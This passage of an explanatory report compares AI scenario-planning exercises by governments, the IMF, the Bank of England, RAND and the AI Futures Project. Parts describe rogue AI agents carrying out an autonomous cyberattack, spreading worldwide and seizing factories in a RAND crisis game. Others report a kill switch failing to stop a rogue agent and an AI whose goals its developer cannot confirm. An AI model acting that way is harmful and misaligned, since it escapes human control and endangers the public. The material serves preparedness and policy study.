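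Asking who benefits also shows a weakness in schemes for people who lose their jobs, because they give nothing to school-leavers who never find work. In the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors.

The department could start now by opening the scheme to first-time jobseekers, adding courses in care and construction, and looking for funding other than income tax. It could also agree a trigger for moving training places from office courses to other courses, such as a fall in the share of trainees who find work within six months. These changes would matter most in Transformation Economy and Take-Off and would do little harm in the other scenarios.

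The exercise lets officials find several flaws in the scheme without any calculation. But it doesn't show how many places the department should fund, or whether a wage subsidy would do more good for the same money. A more optimistic group of officials might also judge the scheme differently, for instance by concluding that it does well in Open Frontier.

It can also be hard to tell why a policy fails, because five of the six scores change between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. The cause is fairly obvious for a retraining scheme, but a policy on data centres might do badly in Transformation Economy because of market concentration, poor international cooperation or heavier use of AI. To tell which, officials would need extra scenarios that changed one factor at a time.

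### Evidence of use

GO-Science says departments across government regularly ask for the scenarios and have used them to stress-test policies. The 2026 edition includes one departmental case study, from the Department of Health and Social Care. Researchers outside government have categorised AI crisis scenarios using the same five futures.

The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it thought what mattered was how the health and care system would use it. It therefore worked only with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. Its staff interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about whether the extended scenarios were credible, then refined the scenarios based on their answers.

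The case study explains how the department adapted the scenarios but names no health policy that changed as a result. Departments may have changed plans without saying so publicly. To show that the scenarios made a difference, a department would have to publish its original plan, the weakness a scenario exposed, and the resulting revision.

### A think tank's alternative

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios of its own in *The future of AI* in July 2025. They differ mainly in whether automated research leads to rapid AI progress and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In Big AI, a few companies control capable systems that still need human oversight. The other three are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each of the five scenarios has two endings.

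The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis. Its researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. These give 512 combinations of answers. The researchers removed combinations containing pairs or triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race without automated AI research, and grouped the rest into ten storylines. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. The centre excluded people from the AI industry from this group, whereas GO-Science's reviewers included staff from Google DeepMind and IBM.

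The centre left job losses out of its nine factors because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The scenarios therefore don't assume the outcome that an employment policy is meant to change, but officials have to estimate the job losses themselves.

Its researchers also removed some futures they considered plausible. They included powerful downloadable models only alongside large-scale misuse, because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small. A government using the scenarios to test a ban on such models would therefore see more of the harm the ban might prevent than of the benefits it would give up. The centre considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it.

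### How quickly the sets aged

In AI Disappoints, the slowest of the 2023 scenarios, AI systems in 2030 still struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close human oversight. By June 2026, GO-Science was describing existing systems as highly autonomous. It cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the longest software tasks that the best models complete about half the time. The time a person would need for these tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

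GO-Science responded by making its least capable scenario more advanced. In Slow Burn, the successor to AI Disappoints, AI does days of expert work in some fields. Both scenarios score 1 for capability, so readers cannot compare scores between the two editions. The new edition is also more pessimistic about safety in its most capable scenario. In the 2023 version, the most advanced system had passed the agreed checks, though evaluators doubted whether they were sufficient. That scenario scored 4 for safety, while its successor, Take-Off, scores 1.

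The new floor was already low when it was published. GO-Science cites a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks that AI can complete. At that rate, task length would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to two working days (16 hours) in May 2026, a month before publication, and to a 40-hour week in February 2027. In April 2026 the business secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government's AI Security Institute had found that capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. If software tasks followed that rate, they would have reached the 40-hour week in September 2026.

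In December 2026 the institute announced that an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its most difficult cyber test in just over five hours. The institute had planned to use the test for several months. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the model devised original attack tactics of a kind the institute had never seen in its tests. The institute tested a version without the public model's safeguards, but the result still shows what the system could do. In both slow scenarios, AI still has limited ability to produce new ideas in 2030.

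AI had sped up AI research without taking it over completely, so one of their limits still held, but even that one looked less secure. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that, in a letter Burnham cited on 30 November, the institute wrote that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". For AI in 2030 to resemble the slow scenarios, progress would have to stop almost at once, whereas GO-Science has it slowing only after 2028.

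Plateau, one of the Brussels scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, is more visibly out of date because it tells a story with specific dates. In it, progress flattens further by late 2026 as good training data and investment run short. Anyone could check that within 18 months of publication, and it did not happen. The British scenarios mostly describe conditions in 2030, so they can still seem usable after they are out of date.

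In December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations that, as a rule of thumb, cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, TRT Haber reported. By that standard, a government would need to revise its AI scenarios about once a year, but the two British editions were more than two years apart.

The slow scenarios are still useful for what they show about adoption. In Slow Burn, legal liability, public opposition and organisational habits restrict the use of AI, and all three could also restrict the use of much more capable systems. GO-Science accepts that high capability might coexist with low adoption, but every one of its scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. A department could add the missing combination by keeping Slow Burn's adoption score of 1 and raising its capability score to 3 or 5.

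## The IMF's exercise on two speeds of AI adoption

The British set did not include a future in which very capable AI spreads slowly. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and advises its members on economic policy, had examined that future six months earlier. Its exercise compared two futures with the same technology and varied only how quickly economies adopted it.

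### The workshop

The IMF ran the workshop on 10 and 11 December 2025 with a University of Virginia research group on the economics of transformative AI. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The first day consisted of talks. On the second, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders from institutions such as the US Federal Reserve, Google DeepMind, RAND and MIT worked through the scenarios. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

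The organisers split the participants into six groups, each with two facilitators, one scenario and a few topics, such as jobs, migration or financial stability. In the first session, the groups discussed what would happen if governments changed no policies. In the second, they discussed the policy changes they considered likely or important. The results therefore mix predictions about governments with advice to them, and the two can differ. For example, a participant might expect governments to restrict immigration without thinking they should.

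In both scenarios, AI matches human experts within five years, and by the early 2030s AI systems and robots are technically able to do most mental and physical work. IMF staff developed the scenarios with the Windfall Trust and took this timeline from the heads of leading AI companies. This is much faster than the typical economic forecast, but it let the groups discuss adoption without first arguing over whether the technology would work.

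### Two paths over five years

In the slower scenario, "baseline diffusion", many countries pass restrictive AI laws and protect existing jobs. Licensing rules and the cost of human supervision hold back AI in services, while safety standards keep many robots out of factories, mines and building sites. Companies keep building data centres throughout 2026. In 2027 investors lose confidence because returns are disappointing, and firms that borrowed to build get into difficulty. The name "baseline" does not mean this scenario is the most likely, and Barhoumi and colleagues stress that policymakers cannot count on any single baseline future.

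In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, governments impose few rules and AI agents help spread the technology. Robots build more robots, some firms have no employees, and a few large companies dominate the supply of AI. People argue about these changes, but nobody takes strong steps to slow them down.

The groups expected faster growth on both paths, especially the second. They also expected heavy job losses on both. On the slower path, unions, licences and political protection keep many older workers in their posts, so younger workers bear more of the losses. On the faster path, job losses are widespread, and households that cannot repay their loans could endanger banks. Runaway automation also reduces demand for migrant workers, whereas uneven adoption may lead displaced workers to move to countries that have not yet automated their jobs.

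The two paths differ partly in government policy, which causes the same problem as the safety agreement in GO-Science's Augmented Growth. A finance ministry cannot use the pair to test strict job protection, because one scenario includes it and the other does not. Subsidising adoption would also push a country from the first path towards the second.

### How the advice compares

The IMF note's summary chart of policy implications does not separate the two paths, so the comparison below comes from the accompanying text. Where Barhoumi and colleagues do not compare the paths directly, the last column is an inference from their reasoning.

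| Field | Main advice | Slower path compared with faster |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Tax capital income and exceptional profits better, and avoid a blunt tax on robots | Same advice, more urgent on the faster path |
| Social spending | Make benefits depend less on having had a job, and help people change occupation | Differs in degree, with payments to everyone a possibility in extreme cases |
| Public investment | Build power supply and data centres, and help smaller firms adopt AI | Same advice, but perhaps less money for it on the faster path |
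| Monetary policy | Use more scenario analysis and consider alternative tools | Differs in degree |
| Financial supervision | Track exposure to AI, limit borrowing and strengthen buffers | Same advice |
| Competition and skills | Develop public AI models, oversee providers and update training | Same advice |
| International coordination | Agree on standards and tax principles | Differs in degree |

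None of the advice reverses between the two paths. On taxes, the reasoning is that governments collect much of their revenue from wages, so they lose income when employment falls. Raising corporate taxes would replace only part of the lost revenue, because companies can move capital abroad. The shortfall is larger on the faster path, and worst for countries that buy AI services instead of selling them. Barhoumi and colleagues still recommend the same remedies on both paths, including taxing individuals' capital income more effectively and using AI to improve tax collection.

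Social spending is the area where fast AI adoption comes closest to requiring a different kind of policy, rather than more of the same. If AI spreads slowly, temporary support and help with finding new work may be enough for most people. If it spreads quickly, there may be too few jobs to move into, and governments may have to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Some participants doubted that retraining would help, because the occupations people retrain for may also be shrinking.

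On either path, central banks would find it harder to judge the state of the economy. They normally treat high unemployment as a sign of spare capacity, but it is a weaker sign when machines do most of the work. AI can also push prices up, because investment adds to demand, or down, because automation adds to supply. The note recommends preparing for several possibilities, particularly on the faster path. It does not recommend higher or lower interest rates, which is the kind of advice most likely to reverse.

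Financial supervisors would use much the same tools on both paths, although the dangers differ. On the slower path, trouble starts with borrowing for data centres, while on the faster path it could start with household debt. In either case, supervisors need to know who has lent to whom, and banks need enough capital to absorb losses. Central banks might also have to offer emergency loans to large non-bank financial firms. Barhoumi and colleagues want conditions on such loans, because firms that expect a rescue may take more risks.

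The advice on competition is also the same on both paths, because a few companies supply most of the AI in each. International agreement matters more on the faster path, where production and profits can concentrate quickly in a few countries.

Public investment is the least convincing case of agreement. Helping small firms adopt AI makes sense when adoption is slow. In a runaway diffusion, when AI is spreading faster than labour markets can adapt, the same help could add to job losses. It might still be worthwhile if it let small firms compete with dominant ones, but nobody at the workshop estimated which effect would be larger.

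### How much the agreement shows

Some of the advice is probably robust. Supervisors would benefit from better data on lending to AI companies whether adoption took three years or fifteen. More broadly, Barhoumi and colleagues argue that governments should not base policy on one view of AI's future and should keep their institutions flexible enough for many. They also recommend tracking adoption, prices and investment in near real time, so that governments can tell early which path they are on. These indicators could serve as triggers for policy changes, but the note sets no thresholds, so a ministry would still have to decide what level of adoption should lead it to expand benefits.

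Advice can also suit every scenario because it is vague. "Strengthen bank buffers" suits both paths, but a buffer large enough for runaway AI adoption might needlessly restrict lending if adoption is slower. This conflict would become apparent only when someone proposed a specific buffer size.

The exercise did not estimate the cost of any policy. A basic income of $500 a month for 50 million adults, for example, would cost $300 billion a year on either path. The path would affect how much hardship the payment prevented and how much tax revenue was left to pay for it. Without estimates of both, a government cannot tell when the payment becomes better value than targeted support.

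The groups reached their conclusions by discussion, without using a simulation such as GATE, a model of AI's effect on the economy. Because each group considered only one path, some of the differences in their conclusions may come from the groups rather than the paths. A second workshop could have reduced this problem by having every group consider both paths.

The IMF's exercise holds technical progress fixed, which makes differences between its paths easier to explain than in the British set, where most of the scores can change at once. But it cannot show how well the advice would work if AI progressed more slowly. That is a smaller loss than it might have seemed in 2025, because the slow British and Brussels scenarios became outdated so quickly.

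The assumption about robots is more limiting, because no group considered a future in which AI mastered office work well before physical work. The case for retraining would be stronger in that future, since displaced office staff could retrain for manual jobs, as some do in GO-Science's Transformation Economy.

### Central banks attach some numbers

Central banks have since started to quantify AI scenarios. *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (Bloomberg, March 2026) reported that the Bank would model a severe AI shock and consider including it in its tests of commercial banks. A parliamentary committee had called for stress tests specific to AI. Deputy governor Breeden told the committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (April 2026) that scenario analysis was under way and would help the Bank check that its wider stress tests covered a broad range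 of AI outcomes. The letter contained no figures for any scenario.

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) later gave figures for a scenario in which investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits. American share prices fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2 percentage points, about 1.1 because of more expensive credit and 0.8 because of lower share prices. British banks had already proved resilient to economic shocks at least this severe in the 2024 and 2025 stress tests.

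The report does not explain where the 45 per cent comes from, and the figure is best read as an assumption about how badly investors might react. Estimates of how share prices and credit affect output have better support, because economists can study that effect in earlier crashes. An impact model can therefore combine data with guesswork.

The Bank of England launched a larger exercise in December 2025 and began its scenario phase in June. In the *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), 46 banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors work through a five-year global recession defined by about 200 variables. British output falls by 4 per cent, unemployment reaches 7.5 per cent and British technology shares lose half their value. The main causes are a breakdown in trade and a jump in energy prices, but AI also contributes. Fear of competition from AI lowers the value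 of software companies, while hardware shortages slow the development of new models and delay expected productivity gains.

Bank of England staff set the scenario's severity by comparing it with past crises, including the one in 2008, and with earlier stress tests. The numbers therefore reflect how bad recessions can get and don't estimate the damage AI would do.

The firms report how they would react, for instance by cutting their lending. The Bank then tells them how the other firms responded in aggregate, and they can revise their answers. Unlike the IMF's exercise, this gives the Bank evidence from the people who would make the decisions, although they may behave differently in a real crisis. The Bank expects to publish the final report in 2027.

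In both of these scenarios, AI falls short of expectations, at least for a time. They resemble the 2027 setback on the IMF's slower path, and neither quantifies what would happen to the economy if AI succeeded and replaced workers on a large scale. The July analysis left labour market effects to later work. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that AI turmoil was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but that officials had not made a decision.

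The fairly reassuring July result depended on the markets for American and British government bonds continuing to work well, and the Bank of England acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if they had not. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November said that worries about government debt had intensified and that the financing of AI had tied more parts of the financial system together. British bond markets were still working well, but the Bank thought several weaknesses were now more likely to cause trouble at once. A useful next test would combine the fall in AI shares with a disorderly bond market.

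In July, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, used recent data and published estimates instead of scenarios in *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, American employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Between 2023 and 2025, unemployment rose by an average of 0.75 percentage points in the countries best prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others. These are correlations, and the best-prepared countries differ from the others in many other ways. The median published estimate is that AI will add about 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

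Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that central banks move gradually and base their decisions on data, because a large interest rate change based on a misreading could do harm. This advice suits the IMF's slower path better than its faster one. Under runaway diffusion, unemployment and other familiar indicators would become less informative just as the economy was changing most quickly, so a cautious central bank might respond late and to the wrong signals. A bank following the BIS advice could guard against this by deciding beforehand what evidence of rapid adoption would make it stop moving gradually.

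## RAND's crisis games and the AI Futures Project's written scenarios

RAND's games cover a much shorter period than the five years of economic change that officials discussed at the IMF's workshop. Some cover a single week. Since 2025, RAND researchers have run small groups through two-hour simulated AI emergencies to find out what a government would lack if a real one happened soon. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also examines one future at a time. Its members write a detailed story in which a policy succeeds and look for the point where the story stops making sense.

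### A two-hour emergency

RAND calls its exercises "Day After AGI" games. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, argue that AGI's effects are too uncertain for the American government to handle mainly through policy made in advance. They expect policy to develop through incidents that demand a response, which officials can at least prepare for.

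Each game usually has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. In some games they act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their assigned department but don't have to imitate its real head. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

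The Robot Insurgency scenario opens with a cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players discuss what to advise the president. The second turn takes place a week later, when investigators know that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. The players review their first advice and decide what to do next.

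A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts then search the notes for the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the playbooks (prepared plans) they wanted. The analysts count implied needs as well as explicit requests, so the final list partly reflects their own interpretation.

The players' experience varied widely. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency games, but 11 of those were in a single game. In another game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Junior analysts can notice gaps in planning, such as the lack of a list of the most vulnerable power stations, but they are a less reliable guide to what a defence secretary would recommend.

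### What the players wanted

RAND has also published results for several other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (RAND, 2026) deals with job losses and the power of AI companies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on games about a race between the United States and China.

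| Crisis | Games | When played | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic disruption | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Real-time data on jobs, emergency spending powers approved in advance, independent evaluation of AI systems |
| Rogue AI agents | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | Fast attribution of attacks, targeted shutdowns, backups for critical infrastructure |
| AI-generated virus | 10 | Before April 2026 | Biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of proliferation, better intelligence |
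| US–China race | 6 | Before mid-October 2025 | Ability to check claims about AI, a framework for working with AI companies |

RAND has also reported on 26 games played from June 2025 to February 2026, which used five scenarios, and on 17 games played from October 2025 to February 2026, which took place in Europe or had European scenarios. Adding the reports' totals together would probably count some games more than once, because both 26-game reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society and all three reports cover overlapping periods. In a post written soon after the first report appeared, Girven, who works on the games at RAND, put the number played at 52. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds, so the published findings come from only some of the games.

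In nearly every economic game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. Like the IMF's participants, they worried that income tax receipts would fall just as demand for public spending rose. The recommendations include emergency fiscal tools that start when job losses cross a threshold, which a finance ministry would still have to choose. The IMF note left this sort of trigger undefined.

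In the Robot Insurgency games, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, which would be hard to get if the United States was already mobilising against China.

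The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyberdefences, isolating data centres that might be infected and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, but in decision theory they would count as robust at best, because isolating a data centre that turned out not to be involved in the attack would cut off its customers needlessly.

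In the US–China games, the players' recommendations depended more on what they already believed. They first learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues could identify the beliefs behind each recommendation, but they could not tell from a game which beliefs were right.

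The 119 participants in the biological games had a similar disagreement about whether AI would merely add to existing biological threats or change them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. But they gave biological surveillance and early warning the highest priority, probably because these would help whichever side was right.

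Players in the economic, rogue-AI and US–China games alike wanted government staff who could quickly assess an AI system. They also wanted to know in advance how the government would deal with AI companies in an emergency. These two requests can conflict. Some players in the Robot Insurgency games suggested borrowing expertise from AI companies, which have most of it. That would be quickest, but a company is a poor judge of whether its own model caused the attack. The recommendations from the economic games include government evaluators who do not have to rely on what companies report about themselves.

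Different players facing different crises made these requests, which is some evidence for them. But RAND wrote all the scenarios, and its analysts were looking for missing capabilities each time. The Robot Insurgency scenario also begins by withholding the attacker's identity, which partly explains the interest in attribution. The exercises did not produce a budget, so a government that could afford only one of better attribution and backup power systems could not tell from these lists which to buy.

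### Finding gaps without testing remedies

The games are most useful for finding gaps that someone can check afterwards. In all four Robot Insurgency games, players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines and leave the rest running, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that made or operated them, some of them abroad. After such a game, government lawyers could check whether any official has the authority to order a carmaker to disable its vehicles. If no official does, that is a real weakness even if the rest of the scenario is unlikely.

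The games cannot show whether a shutdown would have worked, because they have no model of how the players' responses would affect the scenario. RAND prepares both turns beforehand, so the rogue agents are spreading in the second week whether the players recommended shutting down half the country's networks or doing nothing.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with players who have some of the missing capabilities, such as fast attribution. They could then see whether players who know the attacker's identity decide sooner or choose differently. To learn whether the players' decision would stop the agents, they would need evidence from outside the game, such as technical trials on real equipment.

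Some evidence of that kind has come from accidents. Several players had suggested building shutdown switches physically into machines, because a compromised system might not obey an ordinary command. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (2026) mentions a startup that had to pause testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. That failure supports the players' doubts in a way that more discussion could not, though it does not prove that physical switches would work better.

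AI companies also hold crisis exercises. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages financial services, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. They have also considered how to inform Congress after a major incident. OpenAI said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

If companies and officials practise separately, each may assume that the other can do something it can't. A company might expect the government to order other firms' data centres offline, while officials expect the company to have a technical fix. A joint exercise could reveal these mistaken assumptions, as could the registry of response plans that Mengesha proposed.

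### Writing a story in which the policy works

Players in a game have to improvise, but someone drafting a policy has time to work out what each actor would do next and what would follow. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed this as a standard test for AI policies. Anyone drafting a policy should try to write a plausible, concrete story in which the policy makes the world better. If they can't, something is probably wrong with the policy.

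Scenario writers ask what happens next and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. For example, a treaty in a scenario might look stable only because the writer forgot that both governments would be searching for ways around it.

The group applies the test to retraining. Past technologies created new jobs for the workers they displaced, so governments may assume that retraining will help again. In a story where AI can do all office work, the writer has to say where the displaced staff go. If they go into manual work, the writer must also say whether there are enough such jobs and how long it will be before AI researchers automate those too. GO-Science's scenarios expose much the same weakness, but an official filling in a grid can write "retrain for manual work" without answering those further questions.

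Members of the AI Futures Project wanted to write a story in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI system that could program better than any human. They then realised that a reliable agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They also changed their view of what governments should do now, because verification tools have to exist before a pause can depend on them.

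Engineers have since begun to build some of these tools. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware firm's pilot system, which taps the network cables of a rack of AI chips. The system relies on recomputation, repeating some of the recorded work to check that the chips were doing what their owner declared. An international inspection system would have to cover far more than one rack, and Amodo has an interest in promoting the technology. Still, the pilot supports the group's view that an important part of its story was missing.

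A policy can also fail the test because the scenario does not suit it. The group considers a law making AI developers liable for harm in the world of *AI 2027*, its 2025 forecast of a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In that story, an American company has an AI system that speeds up its research fiftyfold. The company is unsure whether the system shares its goals, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. It must risk losing either control of the system or the race, and a liability law does little to help it choose.

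Someone worried mainly about criminals misusing AI could object that this is the wrong story for testing liability, because in the story they expect, the courts still work and can make companies pay. The AI Futures Project accepts this objection, and its members think people should then argue openly about which story is more plausible. They also say the method suits comprehensive plans better than small improvements. Even a comprehensive plan that passes the test may be a bad one. They compare the story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should require but which is not enough to win the contract.

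### AI 2040, the plan the group tested on itself

The AI Futures Project had promised a scenario showing how the American government should act, along with a "policy playbook". It published the scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. Instead of a separate playbook, the scenario has more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification, secret AI projects and the economy.

*AI 2027* had ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research. They pause the development of more capable models until January 2030, when they are confident they can prevent the theft of existing ones. Companies then have to publish their research methods, and AI capability rises under a shared limit. In the mid-2030s, governments hold capability at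 the level of the best human experts for several years while researchers work on making AI trustworthy. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

This slowdown would still change daily life drastically. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with Kokotajlo, note that economic output roughly doubles every year in the story and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. A dividend paid to every citizen replaces lost wages.

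The deal assumes that neither side trusts the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through customer records. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres that both could inspect. The group estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

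The AI Futures Project recommends making a deal and presents the consequences, including that last estimate, as predictions. Some of these rest on rough models. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a post suggesting further research, gives the group's estimate that cutting the computing power available for AI research tenfold would make runaway AI progress about six times slower. The group puts 80 per cent probability on a slowdown of between 3.5 and 8 times.

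Suppose a secret project has a hundredth of the computing power that a leading company would have used, and each tenfold cut slows progress by the same factor. Progress would then be roughly 36 times slower (6 × 6) on the central estimate, 12 times slower at the low end of that range and 64 times slower at the high end. If runaway progress would otherwise take six months, the secret project would need about 18 years on the central estimate, six at the low end and 32 at the high end. The plan needs it to take more than ten years, so the low-end figure would be too short. Larsen acknowledges that the group's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

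The plan was detailed enough for critics to object to specific parts of it. Larsen describes an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that the world would keep accumulating chips during the slowdown. If the deal collapsed, companies could switch those chips to AI research and race faster than before. The plan tries to prevent this by having governments destroy data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses. Larsen thinks a version that limited chips directly might work better, and would like to see rival scenarios for an indefinite halt, an international AI laboratory and a plan that begins with domestic regulation.

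Within three weeks of publication, Kokotajlo had moved towards the last of these, telling Rodriguez that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In August the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* (2026) compared the plan to a fairy tale because world leaders put aside politics and self-interest. This is a little unfair to the portrayal of China, since the group tried to give the Chinese government believable motives, such as turning a race it was losing into a tie. The criticism fits the American side better. The group planned for the deal breaking down later, but the story assumes that American leaders make wise choices, including proposing the deal. Scenario scrutiny is supposed to uncover such assumptions, but the group didn't apply it to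 the government it most wanted to persuade.

### Detail and likelihood

Every detail added to a story gives it another way to be wrong. A story with ten events, each 90 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only a 35 per cent chance of happening entirely as described. Readers may still find a detailed story more likely, because the details explain how one event leads to another and make the whole story easier to imagine.

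Psychologists have found this effect in experiments. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a 1982 test of participants at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. An invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason, yet the second group gave higher estimates on average.

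Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reported that each group tended to think the result it had imagined was more likely.

Neither experiment involved a two-hour game or a long scenario about AI, so the size of the effect in those formats is unknown, but its direction is a reason for caution. A player who has spent an afternoon responding to simulated deaths in Los Angeles may want to spend more on preventing rogue AI than its probability justifies. Readers of *AI 2040* may think a deal with China is likely because they have read such a careful account of how one could happen.

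The AI Futures Project acknowledged the problem in its October 2025 post and warned that writers may also become too attached to one future. Its main defence of written scenarios is that abstract plans hide their weak steps. A proposal to "win the race against China" also depends on a long chain of events, but nobody has written them down, so nobody can see where the plan might fail. The group recommends showing drafts to outside reviewers, writing several scenarios with different starting conditions, and choosing policies that would work in many of them.

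Another protection is to state the odds separately from the story, so that readers are less likely to mistake a detailed plan for a probable one. *AI 2040* puts the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. These are personal judgements. *AI 2027* earned the group some credit for anticipating the spread of coding agents in early 2026, but skill at predicting AI progress may not carry over to predicting Chinese diplomacy.

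The objection applies more to some uses of these methods than to others. If a pause needs verification tools that do not exist, or a government lacks a legal power it would need, that gap exists however likely the crisis is and however the players feel about it. But how much to spend on filling the gap depends on how likely the crisis is, and a vivid scenario can mislead people about that.

Verification may be cheap enough for a government to fund without a precise probability. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A government could reasonably pay for development even if it thought an agreement unlikely, since the tools would take one or two years to prepare and a crisis might not allow that long. Halting or restricting AI development worldwide would be much harder to justify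 on the basis of one well-written story.

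## Two studies that rate responses against a grid of scenarios

Players in RAND's games and writers at the AI Futures Project work through one future at a time. They can find gaps in a government's plans, but they cannot easily tell which gaps matter across many futures. In 2026 two research teams tried to compare responses across a set of scenarios. One rated government capabilities by hand against a grid of possible AI crises. The other used a large language model to rewrite stories about AI harms as if new policies were in force, and then to judge how bad the harms still seemed.

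### Capability lists in Washington and London

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from defence and emergency planning. Planners who use it ask what an organisation must be able to do in a range of crises, without first deciding how likely each one is.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) set out an early version of this approach for civil emergencies. The department's planners started from 15 scenarios, including a hurricane, an influenza pandemic and an improvised nuclear bomb. They listed nearly 4,800 tasks that someone might have to perform, then identified 37 capabilities for performing them. Each capability had measures of success. For mass evacuation, one measure was whether everyone affected could be out within 72 hours of the order, given advance warning.

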